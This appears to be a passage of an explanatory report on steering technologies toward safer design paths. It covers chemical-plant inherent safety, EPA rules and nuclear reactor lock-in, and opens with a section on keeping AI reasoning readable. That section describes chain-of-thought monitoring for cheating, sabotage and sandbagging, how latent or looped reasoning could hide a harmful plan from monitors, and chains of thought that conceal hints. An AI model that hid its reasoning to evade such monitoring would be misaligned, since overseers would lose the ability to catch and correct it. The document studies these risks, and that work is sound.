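# Choosing a technology's design path for safety: historical cases and what they imply for AI

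## What it means to choose a design path, and the choice AI developers face

Engineers can build most technologies in more than one way. Two reactors with quite different designs can feed the same power grid, and two railroads can stop their trains with brakes that work on different principles. Over time an industry usually settles on one family of designs, called a design path, and keeps investing in it, so that each generation builds on the last. Cost, timing and habit decide most of these choices, but governments and industries have occasionally tried to pick a path because it looked safer than its rivals, with mixed results. Since 2025 a number of AI researchers have urged developers to make a similar choice about language models, the programs behind chatbots, by staying with designs whose reasoning people can read.

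### Paths, products and bans

Household cooking shows how a design path differs from a single product and from a whole technology. A particular gas cooker is a product. If its valve leaks, the maker recalls that model and fixes the valve without changing anything else. Gas cooking is a design path, which includes the mains under the street, the fitters who know how to work with gas, the pans and recipes that suit a flame, and generations of improvements to the burner. Electric cooking is a rival path that serves the same purpose. A city worried about gas leaks and carbon monoxide could steer new homes towards electricity, and people would still be able to cook. A ban on the whole technology would leave them without cookers.

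Bans have a poor reputation among people who think about dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds this too dismissive, because locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Choosing a safer design path requires people to give up less than a ban would, because they still get the cooking or the electricity. They do have to accept a safety premium, which is the extra cost or lost performance of the safer design. In the kitchen, that means new wiring, possibly new pans, and whatever a cook loses by giving up the flame.

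The premium tends to rise over time, because each new gas customer spreads the cost of the mains further and gives another fitter a reason to train on gas. Economists use the term increasing returns for a technology's tendency to become more attractive as more people adopt it. This can end in lock-in, where switching becomes so expensive that a design persists even if a better one exists. Even after a successful switch, a firm or country may remain a holdout and keep using the disfavoured design, like a restaurant that keeps its gas range.

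A regulator who wants the safer path can write different kinds of rule. Under a design standard, the regulator chooses the equipment or construction that firms must or must not use, for example by requiring an electric cooker in every new kitchen. A performance standard sets a required result and lets firms decide how to achieve it. For instance, a good gas cooker under a good hood might meet a limit on carbon monoxide in the room. An assessment duty requires a firm to study safer designs and give reasons for its choice, but leaves that choice to the firm, so a builder could still install gas after writing down why.

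Which of two designs is safer depends on the hazard one has in mind and on who will use them, even when both do the same job. Removing gas from a house is an example of inherent safety, which means reducing the hazard itself, whereas a gas alarm only helps to contain it. But an electric ring can still set a pan of oil alight. Judging a single technology can be harder than comparing two designs that do the same job. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield, which protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first. Nielsen reports that some well-informed people call a technology "obviously" defensive while others call the same technology "obviously" offensive.

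### Reasoning in words and reasoning in numbers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The leading models share an AI paradigm, meaning a general way of building AI systems. They learn first from a vast amount of human writing and then by trial and reward, as developers reinforce the attempts that reach a good result. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in current models. Each layer passes the next a list of thousands of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret.

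One pass through the model's layers is not enough for a hard problem, so the model writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and uses that text as input as it continues. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. Anyone who has the text can follow it, but ordinary users often do not, because OpenAI has hidden most of it from them since its first reasoning model. The readers who matter here are mainly the developer's staff and software.

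Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for lay readers, illustrates the safety point with simplified arithmetic. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write down its progress about ten times along the way, and each note is a chance to catch the plan. A model that could pass its internal numbers through the same 100 layers ten times would finish the plan before writing its next token. The notes are in something close to English because the model learned from people's writing, including much in which people think aloud.

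Other designs do more of the reasoning in the numbers themselves, which researchers call latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines two such designs. An ordinary model writes a chain of *T* tokens before its answer. These models instead produce *K* lists of numbers, with *K* smaller than *T*, and use words only for the answer. A teacher model that reasons in text trains a student model to reason in numbers. These designs are attractive partly because they are more efficient. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, written reasoning is often redundant, and language forces it into a sequence of separate words, whereas one list of numbers can hold several candidate lines of reasoning at once.

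Some designs fall between the two kinds. One of the latent designs in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* has a decoder, an extra component that learns to turn each hidden step back into the written step it replaced. Some hybrids alternate between hidden and written stretches. Another design is the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, which passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next piece of text. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model whose internals are public, runs everything through the same 22 layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of processing per token. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it computes more between one token and the next. Specialists disagree about how much that matters. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026)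 describes the alarm among some safety experts after press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the technique. Raschka sees no strong evidence that looping hides anything.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable, and the doubts

Researchers who want to preserve readable chains of thought base their argument on monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing or intends, mainly by reading its chain of thought. The observer is usually another program that flags signs of cheating on a test, sabotage, or deliberate underperformance. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately measures two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer).

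In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk for a general audience, Korbak (2025) describes it as lucky that models reason in readable text. Ten years earlier, by Korbak's account, the field expected capable agents to come from networks that reasoned entirely in numbers, which would have left observers with only behaviour to judge by. Korbak gives two reasons to trust the text to some extent. On a sufficiently hard task, a transformer has to use the written chain of thought as its working memory. In practice, models also often fail to keep something out of the chain even when instructed to. The threat that worries Korbak most is a move to designs that do their more sophisticated reasoning in numbers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also support monitoring the chain, but only as an addition to other safety methods. O'Keefe and Winter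 (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, similarly argue, out of concern for accountability, that gains in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

This claim is still unproven, and one doubt is whether the chain of thought shows what actually led the model to its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rated unfaithful. So the low percentages may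 result as much from the test as from the models' behavior.

In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19% of the records in which another model had committed a violation. Surprisingly, it missed 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. This result is hard to weigh because OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, and the test used only one pairing of closely related models. OpenAI argues in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Both findings may hold in different settings.

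Keeping a model's reasoning readable also clearly adds cost, though how much is uncertain. According to Inc. Russia's summary, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing. A company that answers millions of requests pays this safety premium on every one.

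### Five questions for every case

Historical cases can inform the choice AI developers face only if we ask the same questions of each. The first is whether safety was the reason for choosing the design. Firms and officials like to present commercial or strategic preferences as safety measures, and a design can also turn out safer by accident. Written chain of thought is an example of such an accident. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a way to make models more capable that also happened to be good for safety. Nobody has yet had to defend it against a much cheaper alternative.

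Choosing a design path has little effect after lock-in, and the choice has little evidence behind it if it is made before anyone has tried the alternatives. For AI, whether the choice is still open depends partly on whether developers can make chains of thought readable again after they have lost that readability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor and trained them further, rewarding chains that carry information about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. These were test models with known defects, so the result does not settle what would happen with a leading commercial system.

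Others may refuse to follow a chosen design path. Buyers may avoid the favoured design, competitors may ignore an agreement, and a foreign government may never have joined it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that AI developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The plan, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, depends on voluntary agreement, so any company could decline.

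Checking compliance would be harder for a commercial AI model than for a brake, which an inspector can look at. Raschka tried to find out whether a leading OpenAI model loops its layers, but had only unverified reporting and an ambiguous remark by the company's chief scientist to go on, because OpenAI does not publish the model's internals.

The remaining question is whether the choice lasted. A preference can lapse because the premium grew, because the people who cared moved on, or because better knowledge showed that the restriction was unnecessary. Only in the last case has the process worked as it should. Durability alone is therefore a poor measure of success, since a restriction can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

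### How the choice of cases tilts the evidence

The seven cases were chosen because each clearly shows one step of the work: comparing designs (chemical plants), acting before one design takes over (nuclear reactors), writing the rule (aircraft), getting a divided industry to adopt it (railroads), meeting refusal (the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted), separating safety arguments from sales arguments (the early electricity industry), and lifting a restriction in time (genetic engineering). Cases picked this way cannot supply a success rate or the odds for AI. But one entrenched industry that changed its equipment under a rule is enough to show that such a change is possible, and the details may show which conditions allowed it.

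Famous failures are overrepresented in the historical record, because a disaster leads to an inquiry, lawsuits and several books, while a firm that quietly orders the safer valve leaves little trace. This makes choosing for safety look more contentious, and more often unsuccessful, than it probably is. The cases here also make attention to safety look more common than it was, because each includes someone who raised safety as a reason to prefer one design, and industries where no one considered it are left out. There is no way to tell how far the two biases offset each other.

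The hardest gap in the evidence to fill concerns safer designs that nobody proposed, or that somebody proposed and nobody built. Nielsen thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, without any direct ban, and adds that people have explored much less of the range of possible designs than they might have. A reactor design in use has decades of operating experience, which has exposed its faults and led to many of them being fixed, while an unbuilt alternative has only a few drawings and some optimistic estimates. Any judgment that an industry took the wrong path therefore compares a design tested in use with one whose faults have had no chance to appear.

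## Comparing designs for safety: chemical plants and the duty to assess alternatives

Choosing a safer design path for an industry depends on being able to compare the safety of the alternatives. Chemical engineers have worked on such comparisons since the 1970s and broadly agree on how to make them, but they agree much less on whether the law should make plant owners do so. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced such a requirement in 2017, withdrew it in 2019 and adopted a stronger one in 2024. In 2026 it proposed to withdraw most of the 2024 requirement.

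### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

In 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. It prompted Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, to write "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a lecture published in 1978. Engineers at the time mostly accepted the dangers of a process and then added equipment and procedures to control them. Kletz asked whether a plant needed so much flammable or toxic material, whether a less dangerous material would do, and whether the process had to run so hot or at such high pressure. According to *Trevor Kletz*, a profile in The Chemical Engineer, engineers already understood that these things all mattered, but nobody had a concept that brought them together.

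Kletz originally proposed only that "in designing new plants, we make a low inventory one of our aims" (quoted in Hendershot, American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2012). He did not want to ban plants that hold large quantities of hazardous material. Designers had usually accepted whatever inventory, or quantity of material in the plant, the process required, and Kletz thought many of them could reduce it if they tried. A duty to assess alternatives is a natural remedy for this inattention because it makes somebody consider the question. It is less clear what the duty can do once a designer has considered the safer plant and found it too expensive.

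Hendershot lists four strategies for inherent safety. The first is to substitute a less hazardous material or reaction. Many oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride, which is lethal at 30 parts per million, as the catalyst in alkylation, a step in making petrol. Others use sulphuric acid, and in 2021 Chevron and Honeywell announced the start-up of the first commercial unit to use an ionic liquid, a type of salt that is liquid at low temperatures. Another strategy is to moderate the hazard by diluting the material or running the process under gentler conditions. Alfred Nobel did this in 1867 by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert carrier to make dynamite, an example that AIChE gives in another article. A third is to simplify the process by removing unnecessary complexity. Eastman Chemical makes the solvent methyl acetate in a single tower that does the work of a reactor and a series of distillation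 columns, so there are fewer pumps and joints that could leak. The last strategy, and the one in Kletz's title, is to minimise the quantity of hazardous material.

Unlike inherent safety measures, passive, active and procedural measures leave the hazard in place. Passive measures, such as a blast wall or a dike around a tank, work without power or human action. Active measures, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, need working parts, and procedural ones, such as checklists, need people to follow them. Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable but thinks a plant needs all four kinds. The categories aren't always distinct, and engineers may disagree, for example, about whether a reactor strong enough to hold a runaway reaction is inherently safer or only passively protected. Hendershot doesn't think the label matters if the design is right, but it does matter once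 a regulator attaches different duties to different labels, as EPA later did.

### Methyl isocyanate, from Bhopal to West Virginia

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held roughly 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile, very toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The pressure rose until vapour escaped, drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods and killed thousands of people. Kletz, in a 2009 article quoted in Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, called it the worst accident in the history of the chemical industry.

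The plant had protective equipment, but its operators had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cool, the flare meant to burn off escaping vapour was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralise the vapour could not handle so much of it. One lesson is that the company should have maintained this equipment. Kletz's argument raises the more basic question of why the plant had such a large tank of MIC at all.

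Union Carbide stored MIC in that tank for its own use, so that the step that made it and the step that used it could each continue while the other stopped. If the plant had fed MIC directly from one step to the next, it would have held little more MIC than its pipes contained. Substitution was also possible, because combining the same ingredients in a different order makes the same pesticide without producing MIC. That route still needs phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

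Which design is safer depends on the hazard, as with gas and electric cookers. According to AIChE's article, any change that reduces one hazard will raise or lower others and may introduce new ones. The same caution applies to claims that one way of building AI is safer than another.

MIC storage continued after Bhopal. In 2008, Bayer CropScience was still making and storing the chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, that had also belonged to Union Carbide. An explosion there that year killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank, but the tank survived. The US Chemical Safety Board asked the National Research Council to study the plant's use of MIC and the alternatives to it. By the time the Council reported in 2012, Bayer had already decided to stop making MIC at the site, so the study came too late to show whether an assessment could have changed the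 design.

EPA's latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), cites the Council's conclusion that the best opportunity to adopt inherently safer technology comes early in the design of a process. The history of the Institute plant fits this conclusion. Everyone in the industry must have known what MIC had done at Bhopal, yet 24 years later the plant still depended on the chemical.

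### How a smaller tank can move the risk

Reducing the inventory can also create risks elsewhere. Suppose a plant uses 240 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year. It can install a 60-tonne tank and take a 20-tonne delivery every month, or install a 12-tonne tank and take 60 deliveries of 4 tonnes a year. Assume that either tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing while full and losing everything, and that each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hose failure that spills one tonne. All figures are illustrative.

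| Illustrative figures | 60-tonne tank | 12-tonne tank |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries a year | 12 | 60 |
| Average yearly release from tank failure | 6.0 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Average yearly release from hose failure | 1.2 kg | 6.0 kg |
| Average yearly release in total | 7.2 kg | 7.2 kg |
| Chance of some release in a year | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Largest release | 60 tonnes | 12 tonnes |

An assessor who looks only at the largest release will find the small tank five times safer. One who counts releases will find it nearly five times more dangerous, and one who uses the average quantity will find no difference. The right measure depends on who is exposed. If a 60-tonne cloud would reach a town and a one-tonne spill would not, the small tank protects the town but puts the people who connect the hoses at greater risk. It also puts five times as many tankers on the road, and the table leaves out road accidents.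 A third design, making the liquid on site as needed, would avoid both the big tank and the deliveries, but it helps only if the ingredients are less dangerous than the product.

EPA notes that substituting a chemical or redesigning a process can introduce hazards that nobody recognises during the assessment, a problem regulators call risk shifting. This is a good reason to require a broad assessment by people who know the plant, and a reason for a regulator to hesitate before ordering the same change at hundreds of different sites.

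### From county ordinance to federal rule, and back

Local and state governments acted first. Since 1999, an ordinance in Contra Costa County, a refining centre near San Francisco, has required plants to consider inherently safer systems. In 2008 New Jersey required plants covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act to review inherently safer technology, but did not require them to adopt it.

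EPA asked for comments in 1995 on requiring companies to review safer alternatives. It was then drafting its Risk Management Program, a set of accident-prevention rules for sites that hold large quantities of listed chemicals. Industry replied that firms often did such reviews already when designing new processes, and EPA left the requirement out of the 1996 rule. It changed course on 13 January 2017, a week before a change of president. Paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers would have to carry out a "safer technology and alternatives analysis" and document whether any inherently safer option was practicable, but they would not have to adopt one.

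The manufacturers never had to comply, because EPA withdrew the requirement in December 2019. The compliance dates were 2021 and 2022, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's history of the programme.

In March 2024, under another administration, EPA restored the assessment duty for petroleum and chemical manufacturers and added duties for some of them. These applied to sites within a mile of another such plant, refineries with hydrogen fluoride alkylation, and plants that had had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. EPA counted 662 facilities in this group. Each had to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable and then adopt at least one inherently safer or passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduced risk at least as much. The rule did not prescribe a design, so a refinery could in principle have complied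 by building a protective wall and continuing to use hydrogen fluoride.

These duties are due to take effect on 10 May 2027, but they may be repealed or struck down before then. Oklahoma and others challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 12 March 2025, EPA's administrator announced that the agency would reconsider the rule, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The case has been on hold while EPA rewrites the rule, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026).

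EPA published the new proposal on 24 February 2026. It would drop the assessment duty for existing plants, along with the duty to adopt a measure. Only new processes in the programme's most demanding category would need an assessment, whatever the industry, and owners would have to consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), this is the fourth proposed change in ten years. After the comment period closed, Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA proposes significant revisions to risk management program regulations* that it expected a final rule later in 2026.

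### What the assessments changed

Neither federal duty has yet reached its compliance date, so evidence on results must come from state and local programmes. EPA has interpreted that evidence differently each time it has changed the rule. In 2019 it found that accident rates in places with such programmes were no better than in the country as a whole, and used this as a reason to withdraw the requirement. In 2022, when preparing to restore the requirement, it noted that New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few to draw a meaningful conclusion. It gave more weight to case studies, the Chemical Safety Board's views and its own technical judgement. In 2026 EPA again describes the local data as limited.

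The 2022 reading of the numbers is the soundest. Suppose New Jersey would have had one such accident a year without the duty, and the duty halved that rate. Over ten years the state would expect five accidents instead of ten. But even if the duty did nothing, there would be about a one in fifteen chance of five or fewer accidents, so a regulator who saw five could not be confident that the duty had worked. Chance could also easily make a programme that halved accidents look like a failure.

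Accident rates are also an indirect measure of what an assessment does, because its first effect, if any, is on tanks, pipes and chemicals. Judging whether assessments work requires knowing how many plants found a safer option, how many adopted it and why the rest did not. EPA's argument over the local programmes has been mainly about accident rates. The agency now proposes to collect the missing information for new processes, including which kinds of safer design owners considered, which they adopted, and whether they rejected the others because of cost or technical infeasibility. If the final rule keeps this requirement, the reports will be more useful than another comparison of accident rates.

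Individual cases show that designs change, but not that a legal duty to assess alternatives causes the change. Some refineries use sulphuric acid for alkylation, and Bayer gave up MIC at its Institute plant, but firms also choose designs for cost and in response to accidents, lawsuits and falling demand.

### The case against mandates, and the reply

Industry commenters have long warned about risk shifting and cost, and EPA now accepts much of their case. The agency thinks owners can best judge what suits their sites, and that assessors can reach contradictory conclusions depending on whether they consider equipment failure, a flood or sabotage. Existing rules also seem to be working, since reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Layers of ordinary protection may reduce risk as much as some inherently safer designs for less money.

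EPA estimates that the duty to adopt a measure costs $168.7 million a year, about two-thirds of the cost of the whole 2024 rule. Accidents at the plants concerned caused an average of $277.6 million in measurable damage a year between 2014 and 2023. The duty would therefore have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for itself, or 75% once the cost of the assessments is included. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting a reduction of even half.

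This calculation leaves out some kinds of harm that EPA did not price. It also rests on ten years without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, which is the kind of disaster inherent safety is mainly meant to prevent. A plant that might have a catastrophic release once in several hundred years will usually look safe over any ten. EPA's figures on hydrogen fluoride have the same problem. Six of the 43 refineries with alkylation units covered by the rule accounted for 89% of the accident costs at those sites, so EPA tentatively concludes that most refineries manage the risk well. That may be true, but the accident record provides little evidence about rare, large releases.

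The 662 plants make up only about 6% of the regulated sites but had 27% of the accidents with offsite effects, or roughly six times as many per site as the rest. Part of this gap exists because a recent accident was one of the ways a plant could qualify for the group. EPA also stresses that most of these accidents happened at other plants, but the group is still a reasonable place to look for safer designs. EPA itself has called a past accident one of the best predictors of future ones.

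The strongest argument against leaving the choice to owners is that they do not bear all the harm from a release that reaches a town. They know their plants best, but they have less reason than the neighbours to pay for a safer design. The campaign group Earthjustice makes the neighbours' case in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, putting the number of Americans living under the threat of chemical disasters at over 175 million. That figure doesn't show how likely an accident is, but the number of people exposed explains why the neighbours want a say in the design.

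EPA's preferred alternative is to inspect plants that have had accidents and, where necessary, use enforcement to make them adopt safer designs. This directs spending to those plants, but for the worst accidents, intervening afterward is too late. That was part of the agency's reason in 2024 for a general rule that would make plants act before an accident.

### Assessing without having to adopt

For new processes, EPA proposes requiring firms to assess safer designs, with no obligation to adopt them. For existing plants, it says that studying whether a safer design is practicable, without then installing anything, would bring no benefit. The two positions are compatible because an assessment alone is more likely to change a design before construction. At that stage, a firm that finds it can manage with a smaller tank can simply order one. For an existing refinery, EPA found estimates of $50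 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit, and a written study does not reduce that cost.

The duty may add little for new processes too, because firms often do the analysis anyway. EPA expects that even a further study of practicability would cost them nothing extra, since it is probably already part of their design work. The gain would come from firms that don't do the analysis, and nobody knows how many there are. Kletz's idea was new to most designers in 1978, but chemical engineers have since had decades of books and articles on it, so inattention probably explains fewer of the large tanks that remain.

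If owners must adopt any safer design they find practicable, rather than only assess the alternatives, they have a financial reason not to find one. EPA thinks the 2024 duties might lead refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to limit their study of more expensive options, even those that could prevent more accidents. A regulator could have outsiders check the assessments, but the outsiders would need to know the plant nearly as well as its owner does.

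An assessment duty therefore seems most likely to change a design while the plant is still being designed and the safer version costs little more. That conclusion rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results. Owners of existing plants also have a reason to delay the assessment itself. EPA withdrew the 2017 duty before it took effect and has proposed withdrawing its successor, so a refinery that began its assessment early could pay for a study that the law no longer requires.

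## Choosing before one design is entrenched: light-water reactors

The owner of a chemical plant has the most freedom to choose a safer design before construction starts, and the same ought to be true of an industry that has not yet built much. Nuclear power is the best-known test case. In the early 1950s engineers had sketched many kinds of reactor, but none was generating electricity on a commercial scale. By the late 1960s most utilities were ordering one kind, the light-water reactor, which now makes up more than four-fifths of the power reactors in operation. The US government did much to bring this about, mainly because it wanted reactors to power submarines.

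### Four ways to build a reactor

When a uranium atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms, sustaining a chain reaction. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so they split uranium more readily, and a coolant, which carries the heat away to make steam. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched to raise the share of easily split uranium from the natural 0.7% to between 3% and 5%.

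Gas-graphite reactors slow neutrons with graphite and remove heat with carbon dioxide. They run on natural uranium, which suited Britain and France because neither could enrich much uranium at the time and both wanted the plutonium these reactors produce. Canada chose heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces the ordinary kind. According to Physics Today's *New designs for the nuclear renaissance*, deuterium absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary hydrogen, so the fuel needs no enrichment, but it also slows neutrons less effectively, so the reactor has to be larger for the same output. In a molten-salt reactor, the uranium circulates in a hot liquid salt that serves as both fuel and coolant.

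| Design | What helps in an accident | What makes an accident worse |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | Losing the water also stops the chain reaction | The fuel goes on producing heat, and the water is under high pressure |
| Gas-graphite | Gas cannot boil away, and the graphite heats up slowly | Hot fuel and graphite react with air |
| Heavy water | A separate tank of cool heavy water surrounds the fuel channels | Losing the coolant speeds up the chain reaction until the shutdown systems act |
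| Molten salt | The salt is at low pressure and can drain into cooled tanks | Highly radioactive fuel runs through pumps and pipes |

No design is best on every hazard. A careful assessor in 1955 could have listed most of these properties, but would have needed years of operating experience to judge how much each one mattered.

### From submarine engine to power station

The US Navy wanted a submarine that could stay submerged for weeks, which a diesel engine cannot do because it needs air. Alvin Weinberg and other scientists at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, suggested cooling the submarine's reactor with pressurised water. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, they suggested water because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in it as in graphite, so the reactor could be compact, and because sailors already knew water systems to be simple and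 reliable. The work moved to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, where it was joined by engineers from a gas-cooled power reactor project that the government had just cancelled.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) gives the standard economic account of how light-water reactors came to dominate civilian nuclear power. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the naval programme, chose water while other studies were still unfinished. For a while he also kept a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in development. It went into the submarine Seawolf, but it leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a water reactor. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, the main contractors, had by then finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

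The first large civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, also began with the Navy. Rickover had been developing a reactor for an aircraft carrier and feared that the government would shelve it. As a fallback, he proposed a power station, which would yield information useful for a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the government's nuclear work, wanted more research first but was overruled. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* reports that the reactor appealed to the Duquesne Light Company because it offered a way around Pittsburgh's recent smoke restrictions, with the AEC paying most of the bill. Shippingport started up at the end of 1957.

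The United States then turned to exports. In the late 1950s it offered Western European countries loans and enriched uranium, but its subsidies covered only reactor types it had tested at home. This helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. France had hoped that Euratom, the new European atomic energy community, would spread its own gas-graphite design across the continent.

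In 1963 General Electric announced a fixed-price plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the AEC had quoted the year before. Manufacturers had to absorb any unexpected costs under such contracts and lost heavily, but the low prices persuaded utilities that light-water reactors were commercially viable. American utilities ordered 13 generating stations between 1962 and 1965. European buyers took the American orders as evidence that the technology worked, and American buyers were similarly reassured by Europe's interest.

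Very little of this confidence came from operating experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for a year or more produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

Each plant then gave the next a small advantage. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by a further 4%. American construction costs still rose steeply during the 1970s, as plants became larger and safety rules multiplied. But a rival design would have had to start without trained builders or an established fuel supply, and with regulators who knew mostly water reactors. The AEC wrote its 1971 general design criteria for water-cooled plants. In 1974 it limited how hot the metal tubes around the fuel could become in an accident. That limit could not apply to a reactor with liquid fuel,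 which has no such tubes.

Safety was not the reason for any of these steps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) identifies cheap energy for American industry and technological competitiveness as two stated purposes of federal policy. Power reactors took about 40% of the AEC's research and development budget, so money was not short. People in the industry did worry about accidents. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in the 1950s, Christopher Hinton, who led the building of Britain's first reactors, recalled that the explosion of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure steam boiler had killed eight men and held back the steam engine for years. But such worries affected how carefully engineers built a reactor more than which kind they chose. In 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after a serious accident. The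 law covered every type of reactor, so it did not favour light water, but it reduced what an owner stood to gain by paying more for a safer design.

### How a few early orders can settle the outcome

Cowan's account is based on a theory by the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur showed that when each technology improves with use, early chance events can commit an economy to one of them, and not necessarily the better one.

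Suppose half of all utilities are better suited to light water and half to gas-graphite. A utility gets 10 units of benefit from a plant of the type that suits it and 8 from a plant of the other type, plus 0.8 for each plant of the same type already built. Utilities buy one at a time in random order, and each chooses the type that is worth more to it at that point.

If the first three utilities all prefer light water, they buy it. The fourth prefers gas-graphite and values it at 10, but the three earlier purchases have raised the value of light water to 8 + (3 × 0.8) = 10.4, so it buys light water too. That purchase widens the gap, and from then on no utility has a reason to buy gas-graphite. If three utilities that prefer gas-graphite had come first, gas-graphite would have taken the whole market in the same way, only because the same customers arrived in a different order.

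A lead of three plants therefore decides the contest. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to an article on computer modelling, treats the lead as a random walk that moves one step up or down with each purchase until one design is three plants ahead. If neither design has a head start, each wins half the time, and the contest takes nine purchases on average. If a navy builds two light-water reactors before the first utility arrives, light water needs a net gain of only one more plant, while gas-graphite needs a net gain of five. Light water then wins five times out of six, although it suits no more utilities than before.

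The same numbers show how the cost of switching designs grows. The table gives the subsidy that would make gas-graphite as attractive as light water to a utility that prefers gas-graphite.

| Light water's lead, in plants | Value of light water to this utility | Value of gas-graphite to this utility | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 3 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
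| 20 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

If a government acts when light-water reactors lead by three plants, it can keep both designs in use with very small subsidies. Once the lead reaches twenty, it has to pay each buyer of a gas-graphite plant more than the plant is worth to that buyer, and keep doing so until the gap closes.

The model makes the outcome look more inevitable than it has to be because it assumes that buyers cannot wait, that nobody owns a technology and can cut its price to win customers, and that the benefit of each extra plant never shrinks. In the working paper behind the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if their gains from experience run out. The estimate of a 12% saving from the first plant and 4% from the second suggests that reactor gains shrank quickly. Canada and India kept building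 heavy-water reactors. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors for decades and did not open its first large light-water plant until 1995.

### Molten salt at Oak Ridge, and the French switch

Weinberg had helped suggest water for the submarine, but he came to prefer other designs for civilian power. Under his direction, Oak Ridge developed the molten-salt reactor, which had started as an engine for a nuclear-powered bomber. A small test reactor, which produced about 8 megawatts of heat and had no turbine, ran there from 1965 to 1969. It worked well enough for the laboratory to propose a larger one.

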